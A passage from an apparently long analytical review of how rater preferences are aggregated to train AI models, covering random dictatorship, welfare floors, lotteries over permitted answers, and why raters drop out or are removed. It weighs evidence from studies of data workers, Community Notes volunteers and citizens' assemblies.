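Random dictatorship ignores how strongly a rater feels. In the linear model of Wojtowicz and colleagues, in which a model repeatedly chooses between two options, the loss from this has no upper limit. Suppose one rater prefers a to b by 100 units of utility and 99 raters prefer b by one unit each. Compared with a coin flip, always choosing a raises total welfare by 0.5. Random dictatorship chooses a once in 100 times, which lowers the total by 0.49. (A majority vote lowers it by 0.5.)

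The size of this failure depends partly on measuring welfare relative to a coin flip. Measured from zero, the two answers are worth 100 and 99 in total, so the choice hardly matters. The general proof uses a more serious failure. Suppose one rater gives brevity a weight of 99, the other 99 raters give it −1, and all of them care very slightly about clarity. The weights on brevity cancel, so the best model always picks the clearer answer. But each dictator decides almost entirely by brevity. If brevity and clarity vary independently, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the gain in clarity, which is the only gain available to the group.

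Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much random dictatorship lost on real choices. The table gives the loss as a share of the best achievable gain over a coin flip. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of raters on the two sides of a choice, so it is 1 if raters are always unanimous and 0 if they always split evenly.

| Dataset | Majority margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
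| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Community Alignment (chatbot answers) | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| 412 Food Rescue (food donations) | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Moral Machine (trolley problems) | 0.41 | 41.8% |

Losing 26% or 42% of the possible gain matters, but it is far from losing everything. Wojtowicz and colleagues explain that the worst case arises when a minority with strong preferences faces a majority with mild, opposing ones, which generally didn't happen in these data. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agreed on which direction was better and differed in how much they cared. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the raters' weights and the mean weights.

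If all raters cared equally about every choice and every choice had the same majority margin M, random dictatorship would achieve a share M of the best gain, a loss of 34% for kidneys and 40% for chatbot answers. The actual losses are smaller, probably in part because lopsided choices account for more of the achievable gain, and a random dictator usually gets those right.

### What a welfare floor costs

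On Community Alignment, Wojtowicz and colleagues compared outcomes for the 2,387 raters under a method that maximized total welfare, ordinary pooled RLHF, and a random dictatorship compiled into a single set of weights. They scaled up the raters' preferences until the raters' choices were nearly free of noise. Welfare varied widely between raters under all three methods, though least under random dictatorship, and each method left some raters worse off than a coin flip would.

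Another method tested maximizes total welfare but lets no rater fall below a chosen floor. It works like ordinary maximization with extra weight on the raters who would otherwise fall below it. Raising the floor protected the worst-off raters but lowered average welfare, and a few raters accounted for the drop. Removing one of them from the data would have helped everyone else.

A small example shows where the cost comes from. A model faces two equally common choices, and there are ten raters. On the first choice, nine raters prefer one answer by 1 unit and the tenth prefers the other answer by 1. On the second, the nine prefer one answer by only 0.2 and the tenth again prefers the other by 1. Welfare relative to a coin flip is then:

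| Method | Each of the nine | The tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.30 | −0.50 | 2.20 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.24 | −0.40 | 1.76 |
| Nobody worse off than with a coin flip | 0.20 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Nobody worse off than under random dictatorship | 0.28 | −0.40 | 2.12 |

Setting the floor at zero reduces the total by 18%. The model meets the floor by giving the tenth rater her way on the second choice, which matters less to the others. If the first choice were the only one, the model would have nothing else to offer her, so it would have to flip a coin and give up the whole gain. The loss therefore depends on whether the raters in conflict care about different things. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each further rise in the floor reduces the total by at least as much as the previous one.

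The bottom row uses another floor they suggest, which is what each rater would get under random dictatorship. Nine raters gain compared with that lottery, and the tenth loses nothing. But a developer must know who gave each label and how strongly each rater feels to set such floors. When no floor binds, the method maximizes total welfare, which rewards lying (see the fourth section).

### When 1% of raters favour a harmful answer

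Suppose a prompt asks for help with something dangerous, and 99% of raters want the model to refuse while 1% rank a harmful answer first. Random dictatorship gives the harmful answer on one request in 100, on average. A user who keeps asking has a 50% chance of getting it within 69 attempts.

If a majority prefers an answer other than the harmful one, such as a plain refusal, to every alternative, a maximal lottery always gives that answer. Even without such a winner, it excludes any answer that loses to all the others. Every answer the lottery can give must tie with it on average, since otherwise the lottery would lose to itself, and an answer that loses to all the others can't tie.

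Trained models only approximate these rules. With equal reference probabilities, ordinary RLHF also gives the harmful answer 1% of the time if β = 1, but practically never if β = 0.1. NLHF with a penalty of β = 0.1 (in the notation of the third section) gives it about 55 times in a million.

The 1% follows from proportional fairness. Any rule that guarantees each answer some fraction of its share of first places must sometimes produce an answer that 1% of raters rank first, even if that answer is harmful. If careless clicking, rather than a real preference, puts the harmful answer first on 1% of ballots, a random dictatorship will still produce it 1% of the time.

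A maximal lottery protects users from a reckless minority only if the majority is careful. When there are two answers, it always picks the one the majority prefers. If 51% of raters prefer flattering but dangerous medical advice to sound advice, a maximal lottery gives the dangerous advice every time, while random dictatorship gives it 51% of the time.

### Fixing the permitted answers first

The natural defence is to decide first which answers are acceptable and randomize only among those. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, report two experiments that suggest how much this could matter. One used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, played sixteen kinds of people and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of which were wrong.

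Each group's ratio is the welfare that raters in the group would get from the best single lottery for them, divided by the welfare they actually got. For the worst-served group, an equal chance of each coffee gave a ratio of 1.12, better than NLHF's 1.28. With the answers about the sky, the equal lottery's ratio was 1.74 and NLHF's was 1.36. The equal lottery did badly partly because it gave the two wrong answers a third of the probability. Drawing at random does little harm when every option is acceptable, and a developer can try to ensure this by removing the bad options beforehand.

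The theorems about lotteries hold for any fixed list of responses, including one restricted to permitted responses. Without ties, every newcomer still gains by taking part in random dictatorship over that list unless her favourite permitted answer was already certain to be chosen, and she still can't gain by lying. The distortion bound for NLHF also holds. Gölz and colleagues note that their proof only requires the allowed policies to form a closed convex set, and the lotteries over a fixed list do.

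All these guarantees then apply only to comparisons among permitted answers. If every rater ranks a forbidden answer first, the rule still can't choose it, so the rule no longer respects unanimity over the full set. A lottery can be SD-efficient among the permitted answers even though every rater would prefer a forbidden one. A rater whose favourite is forbidden still gains by joining, but the gain is a better chance of her favourite permitted answer.

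The list of permitted answers must also not depend on the ballots. Suppose the developer forbids any answer to which at least half of the raters object. Two raters rank x first and a second, and two others object to x and rank b first. The rule forbids x, so random dictatorship picks a or b with probability 1/2 each. A fifth rater now joins who ranks the answers a, b, x and doesn't object to x. Only two of the five raters now object, so x becomes permitted, and the probabilities change to 1/5 for a, 2/5 for b and 2/5 for x. She has made her favourite less likely and her last choice possible, so she would have done better to stay away. She could also have lied by objecting to x, which would have kept it off the list and raised the probability of a to 3/5.

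Nobody can list every acceptable text, so a developer needs a filter that judges each answer. If the filter catches 99% of harmful answers, the 10,000 harmful answers in a million fall to 100. That assumes the filter's mistakes are independent of the votes, but raters who want harmful answers might favour the ones that look harmless. Someone also has to decide what counts as harmful, which is often what raters disagree about.

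### Different answers for different users

Under a lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different answers. If the model gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, two users will get different answers 42% of the time. With ten equally likely answers, that rises to 90%. This variety is welcome in a poem, and Halpern and colleagues see particular value in it for creative work. It is harder to justify when two people ask whether they qualify for the same benefit.

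The developer can choose how often to draw. A fresh draw for every request gives the most variety but lets a user ask again until she gets the answer she wants. One draw per user keeps the model consistent for each person, though some people will then keep getting a poor answer. A single draw for everyone also makes the model consistent across users, but it concentrates the risk. In the example of the dangerous prompt, a million requests would then produce no harmful answers with probability 99% and a million harmful answers with probability 1%. All three options have the same expected number of harmful answers, 10,000, and are equally fair to raters before the draw.

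Only empirical evidence, not mathematics, can show whether users would accept any of these lotteries as fair. A coin toss between two people is easy to accept partly because both can watch it, but a chatbot's user sees one answer and can't tell what the odds were, or even that there was a draw.

### When everyone gets the majority's answer

A model that always sides with the majority is consistent, but it may serve only part of its users. RLHF produces a model closer to this as the drift penalty weakens. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and the reference probabilities are equal, the trained model gives the majority's answer 60% of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.01. Halpern and colleagues use the term preference collapse for this effect, in which the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring outputs, amplifies majority views and loses variety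 as training optimizes the score more strongly.

The losses may roughly even out if different people are outvoted on different prompts. But if the same 49% lose every time, they never get the answer they prefer, while random dictatorship would give it to them about half the time. Collapse can also hurt when the developer's aims change. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) points out that training on one fixed weighting of objectives removes answers that would have been best under another. A system that kept more of these answers could still choose among them later.

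In the coffee experiment, which used human ratings, both methods that trained one lottery for the whole population raised average welfare above that of an equal draw but lowered it for several subgroups. Brodkey and colleagues propose a policy that gives different lotteries to users in different, possibly overlapping groups. It needs only one comparison per rater, but it also needs each user's group memberships when it answers. The ratio for the worst-served group was 1.08 for the coffees and 1.07 for the answers about the sky, lower than for any single lottery they tested. They also prove that, with enough data, the policy's distortion is at most D for every group at once and approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite.

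The case for a lottery is much weaker if people who want different answers can each get their own. But some behavior has to be the same for everyone, including what the model refuses to do. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a model fitted closely to a user may narrow what they read and reinforce what they already believe.

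## Why do raters stop contributing?

Paid raters often stop because the work runs out or a company drops them. Many volunteers stop after a single contribution, and members of citizens' panels tend to drop out just before the first meeting. Some people may also leave because they feel ignored, but a study that tested this on volunteers was inconclusive. Developers sometimes remove raters for disagreeing, and a dataset may not show whether a rater quit or was removed.

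### Paid raters

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, including chatbot raters, search raters and writers. They had been with their current employer for a median of one year, and only 21% had been there for more than three years. Most of them still had the job and some had probably started recently, so the median doesn't mean that half of all raters leave within a year.

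Many raters couldn't get enough work. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they got paid for such time. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would lower that to about $13.60 an hour, and eight to about $11.80. Freelancers on Mindrift, a platform that recruits people to train AI, told the Pulitzer Center that they waited weeks or months after joining without getting a task. Mindrift pays per accurately completed task, so they earned nothing in that time. A spokesperson said that the supply of tasks fluctuates and that some contributors start only when new projects arise.

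Companies also suspend or fire raters. In the American survey, 31% of respondents said an employer had ever suspended them, and 88% of those got no pay during the suspension. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. One rater, who lost access for three months and got it back only because a manager stepped in, suspected that an automated system had flagged the account for no reason. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, cites media reports from September 2025 that the contractor GlobalLogic fired raters working on Google's Gemini models who had raised concerns about pay and conditions.

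Sometimes a whole workforce is laid off at once. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 people in Kenya lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract with Sama, a company that did content moderation and AI training for it. During these layoffs, WageIndicator, which collects data on wages, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers with the Data Labelers Association. Six in ten called their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future.

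Distress and monotony also came up in the American interviews. One rater said the work could be so draining that they had to stop altogether. Another described doing "the same thing all day every day", with five minutes for each task. Some raters were frustrated that they couldn't give the detailed feedback that would have improved the model. Their complaint is about influence, but changing the voting rule wouldn't address it, because they wanted to say more than a rating allows.

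Neither survey followed raters over time, so the results show what raters complain about but not what makes them quit. AWU-CWA and TechEquity recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances. Some respondents also had strong reasons to stay in a job they disliked. They valued working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported a disability. A rater with few alternatives may keep working even if she has little say.

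Studies that invite the same online workers back give a more direct measure of drop-out. The thesis *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reviews several, in which retention ranged from 80% after a week to 56% over a year. Researchers mostly tried to raise retention with extra payments. In a study by Auer and colleagues, however, pay affected whether workers abandoned a task halfway but had no significant effect on whether they returned for the next round. This may not apply to professional raters, who rely on continued work for their income.

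Strict standards don't necessarily drive people away either. *Minority Reports* (2025), a paper on the cost and quality of labeling, cites Farajollahzadeh and Glew's 2026 study of labeling tasks presented as a game. Contributors who faced higher minimum requirements on early tasks did better work later and were more likely to stay. This result doesn't contradict the raters' complaints, because a clear target in a game is very different from an unexplained suspension.

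### Volunteers on Community Notes

Volunteers don't depend on the work for income, so their behaviour may be better evidence of whether influence matters to raters. On the social network X, some volunteers write Community Notes, which add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to all users only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

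Many people who write Community Notes soon stop. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) analysed all 2.75 million notes written up to June 2026 in an updated version of *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*. Of the writers who contributed in the first half of 2023, 46% were still active a year later. Among people who wrote their first note in the next three half-years, the share fell to 40%, then 34%, then 31%. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of writers still active six months after their first note fell from 63% in early 2023 to 44% in late 2024. Part of the decline may be because the earliest volunteers were probably the keenest.

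Most people who write notes on X never have one published. X labels only about one note in ten helpful, and Truong and colleagues point out that writers whose notes never appear are less likely to continue. Rejection may discourage them. But commitment may also lead people both to write better notes, which are more likely to be published, and to keep contributing, even if publication itself makes no difference.

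Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by comparing near misses with near hits. X's algorithm gives each note a score and publishes it if the score reaches 0.40. Authors whose first notes scored just below and just above that line should be much alike, apart from whether X published their note. The researchers made two adjustments:

- They left out notes within 0.01 of the line, because X lets a published note stay up if its score slips to 0.39.
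- They had only final scores, and some notes below the line had been public earlier. They therefore scaled the difference between the two groups by how much crossing the line changed a note's chance of ever having been published.

About 69% of authors just below the publication threshold went on to write another note. The researchers estimated that publication raised that share by 9.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. A simpler calculation gave a rise of 3.3 points, which was also not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or quite a large one. The study also covers only the first note, so it can't show whether years of rejection discourage people from contributing.

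In May 2025, a technical failure briefly hid all notes on X, and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. The drop suggests that visible results matter to some volunteers, though some of those who carried on may not have known about the failure.

Interviews support this. Yoon, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interviewed eight contributors for *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024), and a wish to have an impact at scale was among the group's main motives. One cared little about contributors' scores but did care how many people saw the notes. However, these were active members of a community, so they could explain why people stay better than why others leave. Earlier research found that volunteers also like to correct people they disagree with politically, and an author can do that even if X doesn't publish the note.

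The evidence on Community Notes is also of limited use for reward models because the studies followed people who write notes, whereas people who rate notes are more like the raters who train a language model. About 40,000 people write at least one note in a typical month, while 605,000 write or rate notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues didn't measure how long raters stay. Seeing one's own note published under a post is also a far more noticeable reward than anything a voting rule offers, since raters can't see how their labels changed a model.

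Volunteers may now also leave because they compete with AI. A handful of AI systems write most of the notes that X labels helpful, though it is not yet clear how human authors will respond.

### Members of citizens' panels

A citizens' assembly brings together tens or hundreds of randomly selected people for several days to discuss a policy and make recommendations. Organisers send thousands of invitations and draw the panel from those who accept, using quotas to make it resemble the population. Months can pass before the panel meets. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) notes that members often drop out on or around the first day, when it is too late to replace them.

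Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, collected records from three assemblies in the United States and 22 in Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. The pattern was broadly similar in both countries, although different organisations ran the assemblies. The number of dropouts varied, and one American assembly lost only one member.

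The records don't include people's reasons for leaving. Assos and colleagues suggest illness, childcare that falls through, last-minute work and transport problems, which people with less money find harder to overcome. This seems plausible and fits the timing of the departures. Someone who leaves before the first meeting can't have been put off by how the panel treated her views, although she may have expected it to ignore them.

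A balanced panel can become unbalanced when some groups drop out more than others. If 30 of 100 members are under 35, and 20% of the younger members and 5% of the older ones don't show up, the younger group's share falls from 30% to about 26.5%. Organisers guard against this by inviting extra members or keeping alternates ready, but they usually have to guess which groups will need replacing.

Assos and colleagues propose using data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out. A computer then simulates many possible sets of absences and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. It has to consider the absences together. For example, suppose a young homeowner and an older renter are sure to drop out, and the only alternates are young renters and older homeowners. Each alternate shares one trait with each dropout, so an organiser replacing one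 person at a time might choose two young renters. Choosing one alternate of each kind would restore the balance of both age and housing. On real data, the method kept panels closer to their quotas than the usual approaches did, although its estimates of who would drop out were poor for some assemblies.

A developer who wanted a representative pool of raters could use the same method. Companies should have plenty of records for it, since they know who stopped working and when. But they would need to separate raters who chose to leave from those who had no tasks or lost access.

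### Raters whom the developer removes

Some developers select raters by how often they agree with the company. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it made 75% agreement with its researchers a soft cut-off for raters, according to Coyne. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In a 2022 project, Anthropic instead chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It didn't filter them by agreement, although it banned a few who supplied very poor data.

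An agreement cut-off can exclude honest raters. Suppose a rater shares the designers' view on 80% of comparisons, takes the opposite view on the rest, and clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. She agrees with the designers in

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of comparisons, just below OpenAI's cut-off. An equally careless rater who shares all their views would agree 90% of the time.

A cut-off also gives raters a reason to hide what they think. The first rater could pass by guessing what the designers would choose. Even under a strategyproof rule, a rater who needs the job may be better off reporting someone else's preference.

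Comparing raters with each other instead of with the designers has a similar effect. *Minority Reports* describes a 2017 method for finding workers who repeatedly disagree with others and removing them after they have finished their tasks. This can catch saboteurs and people who click at random, but also anyone who consistently holds a minority view.

Removal can come closer than quitting to abstention in voting theory, because the developer may delete the rater's labels as well.

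### Filtering by consistency

A developer can avoid penalising unpopular views by checking whether each rater agrees with herself. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what such a filter does to the result. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and proceeded in four steps:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers kept only the labels on which all three models agreed.
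2. For every theme in which a rater had judged at least five prompts, they measured how much her ratings varied. They divided this by the variation in random sets of her own ratings of the same size, so a low ratio meant that she treated prompts on the same theme alike.
3. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half.
4. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole pool or from one of the halves, and recorded whether the majority rated the prompt above 50.

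The 18.6% of reversed verdicts mentioned in the first section comes from this experiment. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. If the 18.6% combines these counts, letting only the consistent half vote flipped about 11% of verdicts. Some of the flips may have little to do with consistency, because using any random half of the raters would change a few close results.

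Besides removing noise, the filter would lead a developer to train a stricter model, because the consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Demographic checks would probably not reveal this change, because traits such as age, income and political views barely predicted how consistent a rater was. There was also no separate group of bad raters to remove, since the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than a third of the pairs of similar prompts she saw.

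The measure may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose one rater gives every privacy prompt 60 and every self-harm prompt 90. Another gives mild prompts on either theme 20 and severe ones 90. The second rater pays more attention to what each prompt asks, but she scores as much less consistent because her ratings vary as much within a theme as they do overall.

A fairer test is to ask a rater the same question twice. Ghafouri and colleagues could make this comparison in PRISM, another dataset of ratings, because some people had by chance rated identical exchanges more than once. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and they calculate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling budget. They leave open whether filtering raters by this test leads to better reward models.

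### When is a rater owed a say?

Whether a developer may remove a rater for disagreeing depends on which of Coyne's three roles the rater has. The table summarises what each role implies for recruiting and removing raters, and lists the two kinds of evidence separately.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Is disagreement a reason for removal? | Does the pool have to be representative? |
|---|---|---|---|
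| Extension of the designers | People likely to judge as the designers would | Yes, if a rater differs from the designers too often | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | It can be, as a sign of error | No, but it may need to be diverse |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a cross-section of the community | No | Usually |
| Authority | A random, representative group | No | Yes |

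In the first role, the company doesn't owe a rater representation. If a company wants its model to have a cheerful tone, it can hire people who recognise that tone and replace those who don't. Coyne argues that companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound, so they don't need the public's permission on matters of style.

On questions of fact, developers should ask people who are competent to answer, even if those people are unrepresentative. To find out whether a medication dose is correct, for example, they should ask people who understand medicine. Diversity can still matter, because the people an answer might harm are often best placed to notice the harm, and leaving them out makes the evidence worse. Coyne adds that excluding a group from such judgments can also be unjust.

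The claim to representation is stronger when raters report what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. A pool that leaves out part of the community gives the wrong answer, and Coyne holds that the omission also wrongs the people left out, much as their absence from politics or art would. Here the claim belongs to the group, and any member who shares the group's views could speak for it.

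Raters have the most direct claim to representation when they have authority. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The election had a winner, but he thinks a company should seek binding input from the public on how its model handles such a divisive question. Nobody elected the raters, so their authority depends on the group being random and representative, and on the company agreeing to be bound by their input. Removing raters for their opinions would destroy the basis of that authority.

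Even then, a rater has authority only as a member of such a group, not because a company hired her. Most of the paid raters described above applied for a job and follow a company's instructions, so their role is closer to the first. They are owed fair pay and an explanation when they lose their access, but not a share in deciding how the model behaves.

A company creates problems when it mixes the roles. If it claims to reflect community standards but drops raters who disagree with its staff, it undermines its own aim. It may also appear to have made the public responsible for the model's behaviour while keeping control itself.

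The raters' role also determines how to replace one who leaves. A company that uses raters to extend its own judgment can train anyone suitable. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, the company has to find replacements who restore the balance of the group, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do.

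## Would a participation guarantee change a rater's decision to stay?

A participation guarantee would rarely change a paid rater's decision to stay. One ballot moves the model so little that a modest raise would matter more to most raters. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the model ever gives the answer a rater prefers. The absence of a guarantee could matter more, because under some rules a single honest ballot can make the outcome much worse for the rater who casts it.

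### What one ballot is worth

Suppose a rater stays if

m + Δ · v + s > c.

Here m is her hourly pay and c is what the hour costs her, including what she could earn elsewhere. Δ is how much her ballot raises the probability of the answer she prefers, v is how much she would value making that answer certain, and s is the satisfaction she gets from being heard. Since the 1960s, political scientists have explained voter turnout with a similar sum that replaces s with civic duty and leaves out pay. A participation guarantee affects only Δ. With two answers, even the plain grade ensures that Δ is not negative, and the very strong grade makes it positive unless her preferred answer was already certain.

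If 600 of 1,000 raters prefer answer a and 400 prefer answer b, one supporter of b who votes under random dictatorship raises b's probability of being chosen from 399/999 (39.94%) to 400/1,000 (40.00%). If making b certain were worth $100 to her, her ballot would be worth six cents. She would rate several prompts in an hour, but she probably cares that much about very few of them.

Under Borda's rule or a maximal lottery, her ballot changes nothing, because a wins by 600 to 399 without her and by 600 to 400 with her, and b is never chosen. Both rules still satisfy participation, which requires only that voting not make a rater worse off.

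Influence is worth more to a rater who cares how the model answers other people. Over a million requests, an extra 0.06 percentage points means about 600 more answers of the kind she prefers. If she valued each at ten cents, her ballot would be worth $60. Few raters could make this calculation, though, because they would need to know the voting rule, the split of opinion and how often people ask the question.

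Small incentives matter only to people who are close to leaving. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) models this for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Each contributor takes part if the expected gain exceeds a personal cutoff, which reflects private costs, privacy concerns and other uses of her time. If raters' cutoffs were spread evenly between $10 and $20 an hour, pay of $15 would keep half of them. Influence worth six cents an hour would keep another 0.6%, and a $1 raise another 10%.

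### Influence and representation

Under random dictatorship, a supporter of b gets her answer 40% of the time, but her own ballot accounts for only 0.06 percentage points of that. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (2017) distinguishes decisiveness (changing the result) from success (getting the result one voted for). If all voters decide independently, as if by tossing coins, a voter's chance of success under majority rule is one half plus half her chance of being decisive. With 1,001 such voters, each is decisive about 2.5% of the time and successful about 51.3% of the time.

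Success no longer tracks decisiveness when opinions are lopsided. If 600 raters prefer a and 400 prefer b, no single rater is decisive under majority rule, but only the supporters of a succeed. Participation axioms concern decisiveness, whereas a rater who complains that the model ignores people like her is talking about success.

A rule can satisfy even the strongest participation axiom while hardly representing her. The earlier mixture of 1% random dictatorship and 99% Borda's rule satisfies that axiom, but b appears only 0.4% of the time.

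It isn't clear which of the two people care about. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) suggests that satisfaction may depend on a voter's "effect", meaning how closely the outcome tends to match her vote, whatever the reason. The effect is negative for someone who always backs the underdog, and it can be positive even for an observer who has no vote, if she usually persuades the committee. If so, the term s in the rater's decision depends on how well the model represents her, and a rule that gives her a tiny influence would do little to increase s.

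### The model also serves people who leave

Representation doesn't give her much reason to stay either. If she quits, b still wins 39.94% of the time because of its other 399 supporters, and she can use the model like anyone else, so she keeps nearly all the benefit without doing the work. In practice she loses even less, because her past labels stay in the dataset.

Voters face the same temptation, so economists find it puzzling that so many people vote. Meir (2025), in *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice*, urges researchers to model abstention at least as carefully as strategic voting. In almost all models of strategic abstention, only a tiny fraction of a large population votes, even under rules where abstaining never helps. Meir therefore considers the participation axiom "at most a partial solution".

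The very strong grade doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there are plenty of potential volunteers on both sides. Each values being certain of getting her answer at $100, and taking part requires $12 worth of unpaid work. Under random dictatorship, the only stable pool has four members, two from each side. If one of them left, her answer's chance of being chosen would fall from 1/2 to 1/3, a loss of $16.67, so she stays. A fifth volunteer would raise her answer's chance from 1/2 to 3/5, a gain of only $10, so she doesn't join. Everyone outside the pool would gain influence by joining, but not enough to justify the work.

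Real turnout is much higher than these models predict. Meir lists rates of 52% to 62% for US presidential elections and 30% to 80% for Swiss referendums, though only 1% to 14% for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Turnout may exceed the predictions because people overestimate their chance of changing the result, and Meir and Ganesh Ghalme have shown that this could sustain substantial turnout.

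Raters might overestimate their influence too, but they have no way to check. To measure her effect in the example, a rater would need two models, one trained with her ballot and one without. She would have to collect about ten million answers from each to reliably distinguish 40.00% from 39.94%.

### When one side leaves faster

One departure hardly affects the result, but many from the same side can. If half of b's supporters leave, random dictatorship gives b a probability of 200/800, or 25%, while Borda's rule and maximal lotteries still choose a. Their choice changes only if enough of a's supporters leave. If 201 of them do, b leads by 400 to 399 and both rules choose b with certainty.

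Meir gives a similar example, in which 60% of a population supports one option but the other wins because its supporters turn out in greater numbers. A developer who uses a majority rule can at least calculate how many absences would leave the result unchanged, which here is any number below 200. Random dictatorship has no such margin, but no single departure changes the odds of any outcome by much.

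Departures can also cause more departures. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied systems that developers retrain on data from their remaining users. A group that gets poor service shrinks, so the next model fits it less well and more of its members leave. In one simulation, two groups of equal size started with similar accuracy. Small random differences then accumulated, and after 500 rounds one group had almost disappeared from the data.

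The paper's simplest example compares a mean with a median. Half of the users want the model to output −1 and half want 1. The mean is 0, which serves both groups equally, but if one group becomes slightly larger, the mean moves towards it and more of the other group leaves. At the example's leaving rates, the imbalance keeps growing. The median jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ.

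Random dictatorship behaves like the mean and majority rules behave like the median. Suppose 600 raters prefer a and 400 prefer b, and in each round a rater leaves with a probability equal to half the share of answers that go against her. Random dictatorship then slows the decline in b's share compared with majority rule, but doesn't stop it. Under random dictatorship, the first round removes 20% of a's supporters and 30% of b's, or 120 people from each side. Because b had fewer supporters to begin with, its share falls to 36.8%, and after three rounds it is 28%. Under majority rule, nobody who prefers a leaves, while b loses half its supporters each round. After three rounds b has 50 supporters left, or 7.7% of the pool.

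The only direct test of whether raters leave for this reason studied Community Notes volunteers and was inconclusive. If raters do leave, a developer could mistake the resulting rise in agreement for cleaner data. Two raters drawn at random from the original pool agree about 52% of the time. After half of b's supporters leave, that rises to about 62.5%.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, prove a similar result for prediction systems whose user groups grow or shrink according to how accurately the system serves them. If the developer never retrains the model, its average accuracy still rises because the users who are hard to predict disappear, and eventually only the best-served group remains. Retraining with unlimited data and computing power also tends to leave only one group. Groups can coexist stably when training is less than ideal, such as when data are limited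 or some labels are wrong. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that a system may look fair because it has already driven some groups away.

### What reweighting restores and removes

A developer who knows which group each rater belongs to can fix b's share at 40% by counting each of its 200 remaining supporters twice. The model then gives b 40% of the time whether the group has 400 members, 200 or one, so no member changes b's share by leaving unless she is the last.

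The developer can compromise by averaging the fixed share with the actual one:

| Weight on the fixed share | Probability of b with all 400 supporters | Probability of b with 200 supporters | What one of the 400 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 0.06 points |
| Half | 40% | 32.5% | 0.03 points |
| All | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Weighting that better protects a group against departures gives each member less influence. Voting still isn't harmful under fixed weights. If the rule first draws a group with fixed odds and then a rater within it, a newcomer can only improve the lottery in her own group. The rule therefore still satisfies strong participation, but no longer very strong participation.

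A rater also keeps some influence if her group is divided. Suppose the developer groups raters by age and gives one group of 400 a fixed weight of 40%. If 300 of them support b and 100 support a, one supporter of b adds about 0.025 percentage points to b's probability.

But reweighting a divided group to its original size can hide a change in its mix of views. If 200 of those 300 supporters leave, the remaining members are evenly split. The group still gets its 40%, but it now contributes 20 points to b's probability instead of 30.

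The original pool may also have been unrepresentative. *Who Trains Matters* (2026) proves that in federated learning, correcting for who takes part but not for who enrolled can leave an error, however precisely developers measure participation. If half of all users prefer b but only 40% of the first raters did, restoring b's share to 40% still leaves it 10 points too low.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing which group anyone belongs to. It trains the model for the worst mix of users within a chosen distance of the observed data, which gives more weight to people the model serves badly. In a test with a text autocomplete system, it made minority users more satisfied. With two opposed groups and a large enough distance, however, the model would give each group's answer half the time whether the split was 600 to 400 or 600 to 200, so individual raters would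 again have no influence.

### What might keep raters

A welfare floor can give an isolated rater a much stronger reason to stay than random dictatorship does. In the earlier example with nine raters against one, a floor at the level of a coin flip gives the tenth rater a welfare of 0. If she leaves, none of the remaining raters needs the floor, and her welfare falls to −0.50. Random dictatorship gives her −0.40 if she stays and −0.50 if she leaves, so the floor makes staying worth five times as much to her.

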